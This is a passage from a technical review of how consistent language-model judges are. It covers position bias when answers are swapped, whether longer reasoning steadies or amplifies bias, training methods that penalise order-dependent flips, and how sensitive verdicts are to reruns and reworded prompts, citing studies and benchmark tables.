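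Random sampling explains little of the inconsistency. Temperature controls how randomly a model draws its tokens, and at 0.1 the model nearly always writes the most probable one. Qwen3-4B failed on 37.9% of the hard pairs at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9. If chance had caused most of the flips, they would have been much rarer at 0.1, so the swap itself must have changed most of these verdicts. The judge need not always favour the same position, since reordering the prompt can also change which details affect the verdict. Feng and colleagues suspect that judges apply different criteria to different pairs, and a rubric written once per question did reduce IPI by 16.1%.

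SAGE's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Lukassen and colleagues tested 2026 language-model judges on general user questions. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts beyond the share that changed when the judges repeated the same comparison. Newer judges may therefore be more consistent, at least on ordinary answer pairs.

### Removing the explanation

On the easy set, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent when they gave only a verdict. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six more consistent, although three of those six improved by less than a percentage point. The average failure rate on the hard set rose only from 41.3% to 43.6%, and without Qwen3-30B it rose by about half a point.

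Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation and the strongest ones can do without it. Gemini-2.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-8B fit this account, but other models do not. GPT-4o-mini had the second-worst result on the hard set with explanations, and it improved by 8.5 points without them. When explanations were removed, Qwen3-4B barely changed, while the larger Qwen3-30B got worse by 23.6 points.

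The experiment also doesn't remove all reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reason before their visible answer, so telling them to output only the verdict removes just the explanation. Their stable results show that a reasoning model doesn't need to reason again in its visible answer. DeepSeek-V3 doesn't reason before answering, so it is better evidence against a general benefit from reasoning. Its failure rate on the hard set fell from 46.7% to 34.9% when it gave only the verdict.

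Whether DeepSeek's R1 or V3 was the more consistent judge depended on whether they explained their verdicts. DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained R1 to reason. When both explained their verdicts, R1 was more consistent on the hard set, failing on 39.6% of pairs while V3 failed on 46.7%. When both gave only a verdict, V3 was more consistent, failing on 34.9% while R1 failed on 41.3%. The same reversal occurred on the easy set.

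Results were mixed even in mathematics, where thinking helped the small Qwen3 model most. On hard mathematics pairs, nine of the thirteen judges were more consistent without an explanation, and V3's failure rate fell from 49.0% with one to 27.7% without. Ties may account for part of this. Six answers from one capable model will often reach the same correct result, and a judge that goes straight to the verdict may call more of them equal. Writing an explanation can draw the judge's attention to small differences in presentation, which it may weigh differently when the order changes.

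### Reasoning models against other models

Reasoning models do not always rank above non-reasoning models in the SAGE table. Gemini-2.5-Pro leads it, but DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than Qwen3-4B on the hard set, at 39.6% against 38.8% (lower is better). This version of Qwen3-4B has no thinking mode and has 4 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion.

The results by subject show where R1's reasoning helped. On hard mathematics pairs, R1 failed on 27.6% and Qwen3-4B on 37.6%. In every other category R1 was no better than the small model:

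| Hard set category | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| Factuality | 41.0% | 37.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 45.1% | 40.5% |
| Safety | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| Focus on the question | 43.4% | 43.3% |

In the HelpSteer3 comparison, generative judges also had an advantage only in mathematics and code. For many other close pairs, no calculation may settle which answer is better, so longer reasoning can favor either one. But R1 and Qwen3-4B differ in size, training data and developer, so reasoning is only one possible cause of the gaps between them.

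### Judges trained to reason

Training a judge to reason doesn't necessarily teach it to ignore order. JudgeLRM is a family of reasoning judges whose developers used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Instruct models. Feng and colleagues compared its 3B and 7B versions with the models they started from. They also tested M-Prometheus, whose developers trained the same base models on 480,000 examples of assessments and comparisons:

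| Model and set | Base model | JudgeLRM | M-Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, easy | 53.0% | 51.5% | 24.5% |
| 3B, hard | 68.7% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| 7B, easy | 42.9% | 36.9% | 21.3% |
| 7B, hard | 81.5% | 64.3% | 52.8% |

On the hard set, reinforcement learning made the 3B judge less consistent and the 7B judge more consistent. The 3B judge's failure rate rose from 75.8% to 90.9% on factuality but barely changed on mathematics, from 53.9% to 53.3%. The factuality rate is well above the 67% that random verdicts can produce when ties are possible, so the order of the answers must have influenced many of those verdicts. M-Prometheus failed less often than JudgeLRM at both sizes and on both sets.

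Feng and colleagues suggest that the smaller model overfitted to quirks and biases in its training data. Formatting may also contribute. In their own tests for *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the 7B JudgeLRM had systematic problems with its output format, and a verdict that a program can't read properly may look inconsistent.

Xu and colleagues also measured how consistency changes with task difficulty. They ran eleven judges, some trained by reinforcement learning, on three benchmarks covering helpfulness, long answers and summaries, and on JudgeBench, whose pairs require difficult reasoning. The judges were much less consistent on JudgeBench. The researchers attribute this to guessing. The flip rates could also reflect position bias, since a judge that can't tell which answer is correct may choose by position.

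They then built a larger test, ReasoningJudgeBench, with 1,483 pairs of answers to questions in mathematics, logic, specialist subjects and everyday reasoning. Each pair sets a correct answer against an incorrect one of similar length. They report how often a judge picked the same answer in both orders and how often it was right in both. Subtracting one from the other gives the share of pairs on which it was consistently wrong:

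| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.1% | 12.5% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.5% | 27.1% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| CompassJudger-32B | 46.5% | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| RM-R1-32B | 46.4% | 33.6% | 20.0% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was the most accurate and most consistent judge. But DeepSeek-R1 flipped about as often as V3, even though it was right in both orders more often, by 9 percentage points, and wrong in both orders far less often (last column). Its reasoning apparently corrected many of V3's mistakes without making the verdicts less dependent on order.

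RM-R1-32B, which works out its own solution before comparing answers, changed its verdict on a third of the pairs when the answers swapped places. Its developers had trained it on reasoning chains from stronger models and then with reinforcement learning. CompassJudger-32B, which was trained on example judgments instead, was equally accurate and changed its verdict less often. GPT-4.1, a general model with no specialised training as a judge, did much better than both.

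### Training against the flip itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each verdict separately. The judge may see a pair in both orders during training, but nothing tells the algorithm that the two prompts are the same problem. Xu and colleagues changed this with a method they call Equivalent Initial State GRPO. GRPO is a standard algorithm that samples a group of outputs for one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their version samples 32 chains of thought per pair, 16 for each order. It scores each chain against all 32 and against the 16 with the same order, then adds the two results:

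advantage = (R − mean of all 32) / (spread of all 32) + (R − mean of own 16) / (spread of own 16)

R is the chain's reward, and the spread is the standard deviation. A chain becomes more likely in future if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the judge is right in 12 of 16 chains when the better answer comes first, but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, a right verdict gets an advantage of 1.0 + 0.58 = 1.58 in the easier order and 1.0 + 1.73 = 2.73 in the harder one. Training therefore gives more weight to right verdicts in the order where the judge usually fails. The first term, which compares a verdict with all 32 chains, is not sufficient by itself because it is 1.0 for a right verdict in either order. When the researchers trained a judge with that term alone, its consistency barely improved.

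They compared the method with other ways of training CompassJudger-7B on the same material. Every version writes an explanation before its verdict, so the results on ReasoningJudgeBench separate the effect of the training from that of reasoning as such:

| Training | Swap consistency | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original judge | 68.6% | 37.7% |
| Imitating chains from Llama-3.1-70B | 57.1% | 33.0% |
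| Preferring that model's right chains to its wrong ones | 69.7% | 38.8% |
| GRPO, with the better answer first in half of the pairs | 75.5% | 41.3% |
| GRPO, with each pair in both orders and twice the training time | 78.0% | 42.0% |
| GRPO with the two orders linked | 80.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved consistency even without the link between orders, which it did not do in JudgeLRM's 3B version. Linking the orders added another 5 points over the balanced version with the same training compute. The strict rule in *J1* serves the same purpose through the reward, which a judge gets only if it is right in both orders.

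The 7B judge trained this way was about as consistent as GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on 59.7% of pairs and the 7B judge on only 45.0%. The training lowered the original judge's flip rate by 11.9 points. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.4 points, and the share it judged incorrectly in both orders rose by 4.6.

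## Does longer reasoning make verdicts steadier?

More reasoning made verdicts slightly steadier in a test where a model judged pairs of answers. Results conflict in studies that varied reasoning length for multiple-choice questions, business decisions, investment choices and document searches.

Longer reasoning could plausibly make verdicts more or less consistent. A judge may initially favour an answer for an irrelevant reason, such as which answer came first, and further reasoning gives it a chance to correct that bias. Dual-process theories in psychology similarly hold that slow deliberation can override biases produced by fast, associative thinking. But a language model generates each token based on all the tokens before it. If an early sentence favours the first answer, later sentences build on it, and a longer chain of thought gives the bias more chances to grow.

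### One judge at three levels of effort

Some reasoning models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Feng and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with low, medium and high settings, as a judge on SAGE. From low to high effort, its verdicts flipped less often when the answers swapped places and came closer to fitting a single ranking. The model and the answer pairs stayed the same, so the setting caused the improvement.

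Feng and colleagues call the gain from longer reasoning "minor". Using a fixed rubric for each question helped more. It reduced flips and cut inconsistencies with a single ranking by 11.0%. A judge that reasons for longer about one prompt may still choose different criteria for the next, whereas a fixed rubric keeps the criteria the same for each question.

### Longer chains and stronger position bias

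*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) supports the second prediction, with evidence from multiple-choice questions. It tested DeepSeek-R1, two models of 7–8 billion parameters distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output), and two base models prompted to write a chain of thought. The questions came from MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GPQA, three tests of knowledge and science, and there were thirteen configurations in all. For each question, the study computed a Position Bias Score, which is higher when a model's choice depends more on the position of the options.

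In twelve of the thirteen configurations, questions with longer chains had higher bias scores. The partial correlations between chain length and bias, which control for accuracy, ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, meaning that length was associated with about 1% to 17% of the remaining variation in bias. When the researchers sorted the questions into quarters by chain length, bias rose from each quarter to the next in all twelve configurations they class as open-weight.

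Models that answered directly had a different kind of bias, which was strong in a Llama model and weak in a Qwen model. The study concludes that a chain of thought replaces this bias with one that accumulates over the chain. If so, turning on reasoning could reduce a model's average bias and still leave its longest chains the least reliable. Jayarao and colleagues found such a reduction in their small Qwen3 judge.

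### Hard questions can produce the same correlation

Reasoning length and position bias can rise together even if neither affects the other. Suppose a model picks the first option whenever it can't work out the answer, which happens on 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and that it writes 500 tokens on an easy question and 2,000 on a hard one. Longer chains will then show more position bias, even though shortening them wouldn't reduce it. Controlling for accuracy removes only part of this problem, because two questions can differ in difficulty even when the model gets them right equally often.

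Bias could also lengthen the reasoning. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) compared reasoning models' direct answers with the answers they reached after reasoning. The models wrote at least 21% more on the half of the questions where the two answers differed more. On a Chinese character-counting task, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 736 tokens on that half and 557 on the other. A model that starts with a strong bias towards option A may therefore write more because it has more bias to correct.

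The same problem arises with the opposite correlation. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models made numerical estimates in which one side of a threshold was "bad" by their own values. Most models were less biased when they reasoned for longer, and Claude Opus 4.7 showed this pattern on eight of nine questions. But the models also reasoned for longer, and made more separate estimates, when their first estimate fell on the bad side. *Value Leakage* therefore warns against taking the correlation as evidence that longer reasoning prevents bias.

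### Restarting a chain partway

*More Thinking, More Bias* includes an experiment that addresses much of this problem. The researchers cut a finished chain of thought at different points and had the model continue from each one. Early and late cuts in the same chain share the question, the options and the model, so a difference in results must come from the text the model wrote between the cuts, or from chance, rather than from the question's difficulty.

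Restarts from later points more often moved the answer towards the position the model favoured. For R1-Qwen-7B, one of the distilled models, the share of such shifts rose from 16% to 32%. This supports the claim that bias accumulates as the chain grows much better than the correlation does. However, the study grouped restarts by their absolute position in the chain, and only long chains have late positions. Hard questions tend to produce long chains, so some of the rise could still reflect harder questions unless the same chains supplied both the early and the late restarts.

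Restarting a chain also differs from asking the model for less effort, since a model set to lower effort may reason differently from the first sentence. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports an experiment with shortened chains, on decisions in which a model may put protecting someone ahead of the consequences. The researchers kept the first 64, 128 or 256 tokens of a chain, or all of it, and then made the model answer. Shorter chains gave fewer protection-first answers in ten of twelve comparisons and the same number in the other two, but the effect did not grow steadily with length. They likewise say that readers should not equate such cuts with a change of effort setting. So the restart results for R1-Qwen-7B don't contradict gpt-oss-120b's gain at higher effort.

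The full DeepSeek-R1 had almost no position bias overall, with a score of 0.019, but its score rose to 0.071 in the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning chains. *More Thinking, More Bias* suggests that accuracy hides the bias in large models without removing its cause. Judges often aren't accurate enough on close pairs for the bias to stay hidden, as R1's many flips on SAGE's hard set suggest.

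### Requested effort and actual length

A higher limit on reasoning doesn't guarantee more of it. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for four reasoning models and recorded how many tokens each actually used:

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
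| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 thinking model | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

An eightfold increase in the reasoning limit raised the amount of reasoning Claude used by 42% and R1 by 4%. R1 exceeded the lowest limit on 79% of calls. GPT-5.1's use hardly changed because the service relaying the requests converted each limit into an effort level. A study that compared only the limits would have found that longer reasoning had no effect in GPT-5.1, even though the model had reasoned for hardly any longer.

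Kraishan used 30 short management scenarios covering six biases familiar from research on people. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Each scenario had a plain version and a version with the biasing detail, and models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score for a scenario is

s = k · (average with the detail − average without it) / (number of options − 1)

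where k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. The size of s, whatever its sign, measures how much the irrelevant detail matters.

The study compared each reasoning model with a non-reasoning counterpart from the same family. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the counterpart used the same weights with thinking turned off. R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model can't turn thinking off, so they were compared with DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 chat model. The reasoning model was slightly more biased in all four families. The average difference in bias was 0.031, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so reasoning may have made no difference.

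Bias also did not reliably fall as a model used more tokens. Claude's reasoning ranged from none to about 800 tokens, and each doubling changed the size of its bias by 0.003. The other models covered narrow ranges, and none of these results can establish how tens of thousands of tokens would affect bias.

Telling the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, though with so few scenarios the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). This finding resembles the rubric result in SAGE, where a specific instruction also helped more than extra reasoning.

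Kraishan's scenarios don't test position bias or the comparison of two answers, so they apply only loosely to judges. The token counts are more directly useful. SAGE's low, medium and high are also settings, so we can't work out the gain per extra token without knowing how much the judge wrote at each one.

### More even performance across positions

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, reached a far more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They ran MMLU four times on each model, putting every correct answer at A in the first run, then at B, C and D in the others, and measured the gap between the model's best and worst accuracy. Without reasoning or examples, Qwen3-235B had a gap of 12.1 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap to 2.7 points.

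The same sentence narrowed the gap in six of eight models. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's widened from 1.6 to 3.4. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, reasoning widened GPT-5.2's gap from 2.2 to 8.1. Even with the instruction to think step by step, large gaps remained in other languages, including 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 27.5 for Qwen3-30B in Japanese.

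Li and colleagues then switched on the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V3.2, which writes a much longer chain of reasoning, and its accuracy became more even across the four places. The same happened in a task where they moved the only document containing the answer through a list of 20. To see why, they examined 65 questions on which thinking helped. Without thinking, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of them and had missed the most relevant document in 28%. They could not explain the rest.

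The claim that thinking models are "almost immune" to position bias is too strong to rest on tests of two DeepSeek models. The newer one, DeepSeek-V4, already showed little position bias on the multiple-choice questions without thinking, and its accuracy fell slightly when thinking was on.

These results can fit with *More Thinking, More Bias*. Li and colleagues compared a model with and without thinking over all questions, while *More Thinking, More Bias* compared short and long chains with reasoning already on. R1's near-zero overall score agrees with Li and colleagues' finding, and its higher score in the longest quarter agrees with the other paper's.

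High accuracy limits this gap, just as it limits flips. A model that is right at least 95% of the time in every place can't have a gap above 5 points. The gap has no such limit for preference verdicts on close pairs. The document results should carry over best to judging tasks that require finding a decisive fact in a long answer or checking one claim against another. They are much less informative about choices between two sound answers that differ in tone or emphasis.

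### Choices that depend on preference

Investment choices come closer to that case. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose between assets with different returns and risks. For example, one asset has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while another has 12% and 20%. Neither is correct, because the choice depends on how much risk the investor will accept.

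Adding a chain of thought increased position bias in three of four models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and reversed it in the fourth, Qwen 3. This compared some reasoning with none, so it doesn't show the effect of longer reasoning. The models are also small, and each option had only two numbers, which is much less to reason about than a full answer. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the gains on MMLU extend to preferences.

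Buchanan and Foster's main experiments help explain why close pairs are the worst affected. Models replied with a single letter, A or B, and the researchers measured the strength of a model's preference as the difference between the two letters' logits, the scores behind their probabilities. Moving an option changed that strength more readily than it changed which option the model preferred.

Let g be the model's preference for X over Y based on content, and b the bonus for coming first. The difference in favour of X is then:

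X first: g + b
X second: g − b

If the model always picks the option with the higher score, swapping the order flips its choice only when the position bonus b is larger in absolute size than the content gap g. With b = 0.5 and a far pair with g = 2, X leads by 2.5 in one order and 1.5 in the other, so it wins both times. With a close pair with g = 0.3, X leads by 0.8 in one order but trails by 0.2 in the other, so the choice flips. Longer reasoning makes such a judge steadier if it strengthens the content preference more than the position bonus.

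*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) found that reasoning can increase either agreement or disagreement between decisions. It tracked models' probabilities through the chain of thought on pairs of cases that should receive the same decision. Reasoning made the model more confident in whichever decision it was already drifting towards in each case. Sometimes this brought the two decisions together and removed a bias. When biased reasoning appeared partway through, the rest of the chain amplified it into a confident disagreement. The study tested fairness, but a swap test, which shows a judge the same two responses in both orders, has the same structure. On a close pair, the judge's reasoning may focus on a strength of X when X comes first and a strength of Y when Y comes first, and a longer chain can then make the judge more confident in both conflicting verdicts.

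## Do verdicts survive rewording and repetition?

Judges change some verdicts when given the same prompt again, and usually a few more when the instruction is reworded. In a test of GPT-4.1, verdicts changed much more often between runs when the judge reasoned first. Whether reasoning makes verdicts less sensitive to rewording is still an open question.

Rewording can change either the instruction to the judge or the answers it reads. Results from rewording the answers are harder to interpret, because a paraphrase can make an answer slightly better or worse, so a new verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

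### Measuring rewording against repetition

How often a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt is the baseline for measuring the effect of rewording. If a judge gives the same verdict on 90% of reruns and 85% of rewordings, the wording accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points of disagreement.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4.1 to compare two models' answers to 500 difficult prompts at temperature zero. Adding a description of the task as coding assistance changed the outcome on 23.3% of prompts. However, rerunning the same instructions, with or without the description, changed about 19.5% of outcomes on average, so the description accounted for less than 4 percentage points.

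The subtraction can also make a judge look more robust than it is. Take a pair on which one wording gives the judge a 60% chance of picking A and another wording gives it a 40% chance. If the judge draws its verdicts at random with those probabilities, two runs of the same prompt agree 52% of the time and runs with different wordings agree 48% of the time, a loss of 4 points. If it always outputs the more probable verdict, it picks A every time with the first wording and B every time with the second, a loss of 100 points. In general, with repeat agreement averaged over the two wordings,

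expected loss = ½ · Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of verdict k under each wording. The more random the verdicts, the closer together p and q tend to be, and the smaller the measured loss.

Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this happen with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they tested first through a direct connection and then through an agent harness, software that wraps a model so that it can carry out tasks. On preference pairs, the harness lowered agreement between wordings from 89.6% to 86.9% and repeat agreement from 96.5% to 88.1%. Because repeat agreement fell more, the measured effect of rewording shrank from 8.1 points to 1.2, even though Haiku had become less consistent in both respects.

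### Running the same prompt again

In June 2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?* reported an experiment in which two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of good answers to questions on subjects from coding to ethics. Each model judged each pair 50 times. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the judge's own most common verdict on that pair. The median question had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while the worst had a rate of 56%. Rates above 50% were possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

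These rates measure how often a judge departs from its usual verdict, so they are lower than the rate at which two runs disagree with each other. If 14% of a judge's verdicts on a question differ from its usual one, two runs picked at random disagree about 24% of the time, because either run can be the one that differs.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so its figures mix random variation with position bias. At temperature zero the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, but GPT-4.1-mini still split evenly on one question. The study attributes the remaining variation to small numerical differences in the provider's computers, but because the order was shuffled, a judge that always picked the first answer would also produce an even split.

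Yorke's design avoids this problem because GPT-4.1 judges every pair in both orders on every run. The average of the two verdicts then gives a win for one model, a win for the other or a tie. Half of the instructions told the judge to reason before its verdict, and half asked for the verdict alone. The table shows how many outcomes changed when Yorke reran the same instructions:

| Instructions | Reasoning first | Verdict only |
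|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| Original criteria, with coding description | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy-first criteria | 19.3% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy-first criteria, with coding description | 19.3% | 3.4% |

Outcomes changed 2.5 to 10 times as often when the judge reasoned first. But under the original criteria, the reasoning prompt also includes instructions for the judge to write its own answer and look for errors, which the verdict-only prompt lacks. The accuracy-first prompts don't include the instruction to write an answer, and the gap there is even larger, so that instruction can't be the whole explanation.

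Some of the verdict-only judge's consistency may come from position bias rather than from judging the answers' quality. If a judge always favours whichever answer comes first, its verdicts for the two answer orders cancel out and every run ends in a tie. Ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of outcomes when Yorke replaced the default prompt with its verdict-only version.

Outcomes changed most often on close pairs. Where a separate run of the default prompt had produced an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed between runs, compared with about 5% where it had shown a strong preference. The changes also mostly cancelled out. Between the first two default runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score moved by only about one point. That is stable enough to compare two models, but a developer who used the individual outcomes as training labels would get different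 labels for a fifth of the prompts from one run to the next.

### How reasoning can add variation

Even at temperature zero, tiny rounding differences can change which token has the highest probability. A judge that replies with one letter can diverge from its previous run only at that letter, while a judge that writes a chain of thought can diverge at any token, and all the later text depends on the change. If each token had a 0.1% chance of coming out differently, a one-token reply would be the same in 99.9% of reruns, but a 500-token chain would be the same in only 61%.

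Different text matters most when it leads the judge to different criteria. Consider again the user who asked for two ocean animals. A chain that begins with what the user requested will probably favour "Dolphin and shark", while one that begins with helpfulness may favour the longer answer. If 70% of chains pick the short answer and 30% the long one, two runs agree

0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time, even if every chain ends in a confident verdict. A judge that goes straight to the more probable letter at temperature zero would nearly always repeat itself.

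Reasoning can also make reruns more consistent. In arithmetic, reasoning chains can reach the same result by different methods. If 98% of chains reach the correct answer, two runs agree about 96% of the time.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) measured the consistency of verdicts and justifications separately. Four judges answered yes-or-no questions about text written for human-resources departments and justified each verdict. Verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time across reruns, but on some questions that required counting, the most common justification appeared in only about 19% of runs. A judge might count 155 words in one run and 162 in the next, and still say both times that the text is under a 200-word limit. But when a judge compares two responses of similar quality, a small change in the emphasis of its reasoning can reverse the verdict.

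Lowering the temperature reduces the variation across reruns. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), where models scored essays, using a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero accounted for between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the judge. But this option isn't always available for reasoning models. Madur notes in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) that Anthropic's extended thinking mode does not accept a temperature of zero.

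### Rewording the instruction

JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, is the largest of these tests of rewording. They first released it in April 2026 with 75 items, but withdrew that version after review. One of its faults was that the correct answer always came first in pairwise items, so a judge that always replied "A" looked perfect. They then rebuilt it with 880 items from human-labelled datasets and tested 25 judges. Each judge is given an item four times, twice with each of two wordings.

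The tasks are to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, say whether a statement is true, choose the better of two responses, and choose the passage more relevant to a query. The table includes only judges with enough data and at least 90% repeat agreement on the task:

| Task | Reply | Judges | Average loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy | yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
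| Preferred response | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses under 2 points as too small to matter in practice. They also account for the likelihood that judges from the same developer share weaknesses (seven of the 25 come from one developer). With that adjustment, the losses on coherence and factual accuracy are clearly above 2 points, but those on preference and relevance might not be.

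Most of the extra loss on coherence comes from the rating scale. When the researchers merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. A one-point shift changes a verdict on a five-point scale, but a pairwise verdict changes only when the judge picks the other response. A pairwise verdict can therefore stay the same even when the judge's preference shifts, so the smaller loss on preference pairs is partly due to the format.

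Individual judges differed widely. On preference pairs, Gemma 4 31B lost 0.4 points, while Llama 4 Scout lost 13.1. Within Qwen3, the only family where model sizes could be compared, larger models weren't reliably more robust.

JudgeSense includes many models that can reason, but it tells us little about what reasoning does. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever the provider allowed it and limited every reply to 1,024 tokens. The closest comparison is between Magistral Small, from Mistral's line of reasoning models, and the ordinary Mistral Small:

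| Task | Magistral Small | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 12.4 points lost | 12.6 points lost |
| Factual accuracy | 14.0 points lost | 11.4 points lost |
| Relevance | 8.8 points lost | 11.4 points lost |

Neither model is consistently more robust, and Magistral may not have been reasoning during the test.

Repeat agreement doesn't separate the two groups either. Six judges repeated fewer than 80% of their coherence ratings at temperature zero, and all six belong to model families with a thinking mode (DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 and the two smaller Qwen3 models). Some of them may have reasoned despite the setting. But Qwen3-32B, which has the same thinking mode as the smaller Qwen3 models, repeated 97.6% of its ratings.

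JudgeSense assumes that its paired wordings ask for the same thing, and no independent person or model checked this. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), annotators rated how far four paraphrases of each judge prompt asked for the same task as the original, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. The researchers then gave all five versions to GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B. Most of the prompts asked for a score or a yes-or-no reply about one answer, so the study tests pointwise judges more than pairwise ones.

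The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At a temperature close to zero, five identical runs had a kappa of 0.89. The five wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's main results table, although its text gives 0.24. People given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80, so even if 0.40 is correct, the models were much more sensitive to wording than people were.

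Repeating identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7 gave a kappa of 0.39, about as low as rewording prompts at near-zero temperature. The two tests used different samples, so the match may be partly coincidence, but sampling can evidently change a judge's replies about as much as a new instruction does. For a reasoning judge that samples its chain of thought, a single run per wording could not separate the effect of rewording from that of sampling.

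Of the five models, only gpt-oss-120b has adjustable reasoning effort. It had the highest agreement across wordings when judging whether an answer was correct (0.85, with the next model at 0.47), but the lowest when judging whether a reply was interesting (0.15). That fits the swap tests, where reasoning helped most on questions with a checkable answer. But this is only one model, and it differs from the others in much more than reasoning.

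Subasic and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1 and suggest that the problem persists across model generations. But their figures measure agreement between the two models, not how either one responds to rewording.

Rewording the prompt can change which model ranks higher. When judges ranked four models on factual question answering, positions in the ranking changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, but on one set of everyday dialogues the ranking never changed.

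### Rewording the answer

Scalar and generative models both lost accuracy when researchers paraphrased benchmark pairs. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, altered single answers and checked whether four judges still gave the expected verdict. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, mainly need a yes-or-no verdict on harmful content, while Persuade needs a mark from 1 to 6 for a student essay. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one:

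| Change to the answer | FORTRESS | HarmBench | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Spacing or indentation (range over three tests) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrasing. The results on HarmBench and Persuade support this, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did more damage than any layout change.

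These percentages must reflect the judges' accuracy or chance as well as their consistency. The judges gave the expected mark to 37.5% of unchanged essays and 60.0% of paraphrased ones, but paraphrasing an essay can't make a judge more consistent than leaving it alone. Most tests used about ten items, so one different verdict can move a judge's score by about ten percentage points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, had the highest average of the four judges on Persuade and the lowest on FORTRESS. Llama 4 Maverick, which has no thinking mode, did best on FORTRESS and HarmBench. These results don't suggest that reasoning gives a general advantage, though the evidence is weak because there were so few items.

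### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning on robustness to rewording, and we know of no other that does. A direct test would have one model judge the same pairs with reasoning on and off, using several wordings and repeating each one. Jayarao and colleagues turned thinking on and off, and Feng and colleagues removed the written explanation, but their tests changed the order or content of the answers or added misleading cues. JudgeSense changed the wording but switched reasoning off where possible.

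*The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two prompts, the second of which changed the wording and added step-by-step instructions. The most common verdict over 20 runs differed between the prompts in 5 of 20 cases, and verdicts generally varied more between runs with the second prompt. Either change could be the cause.

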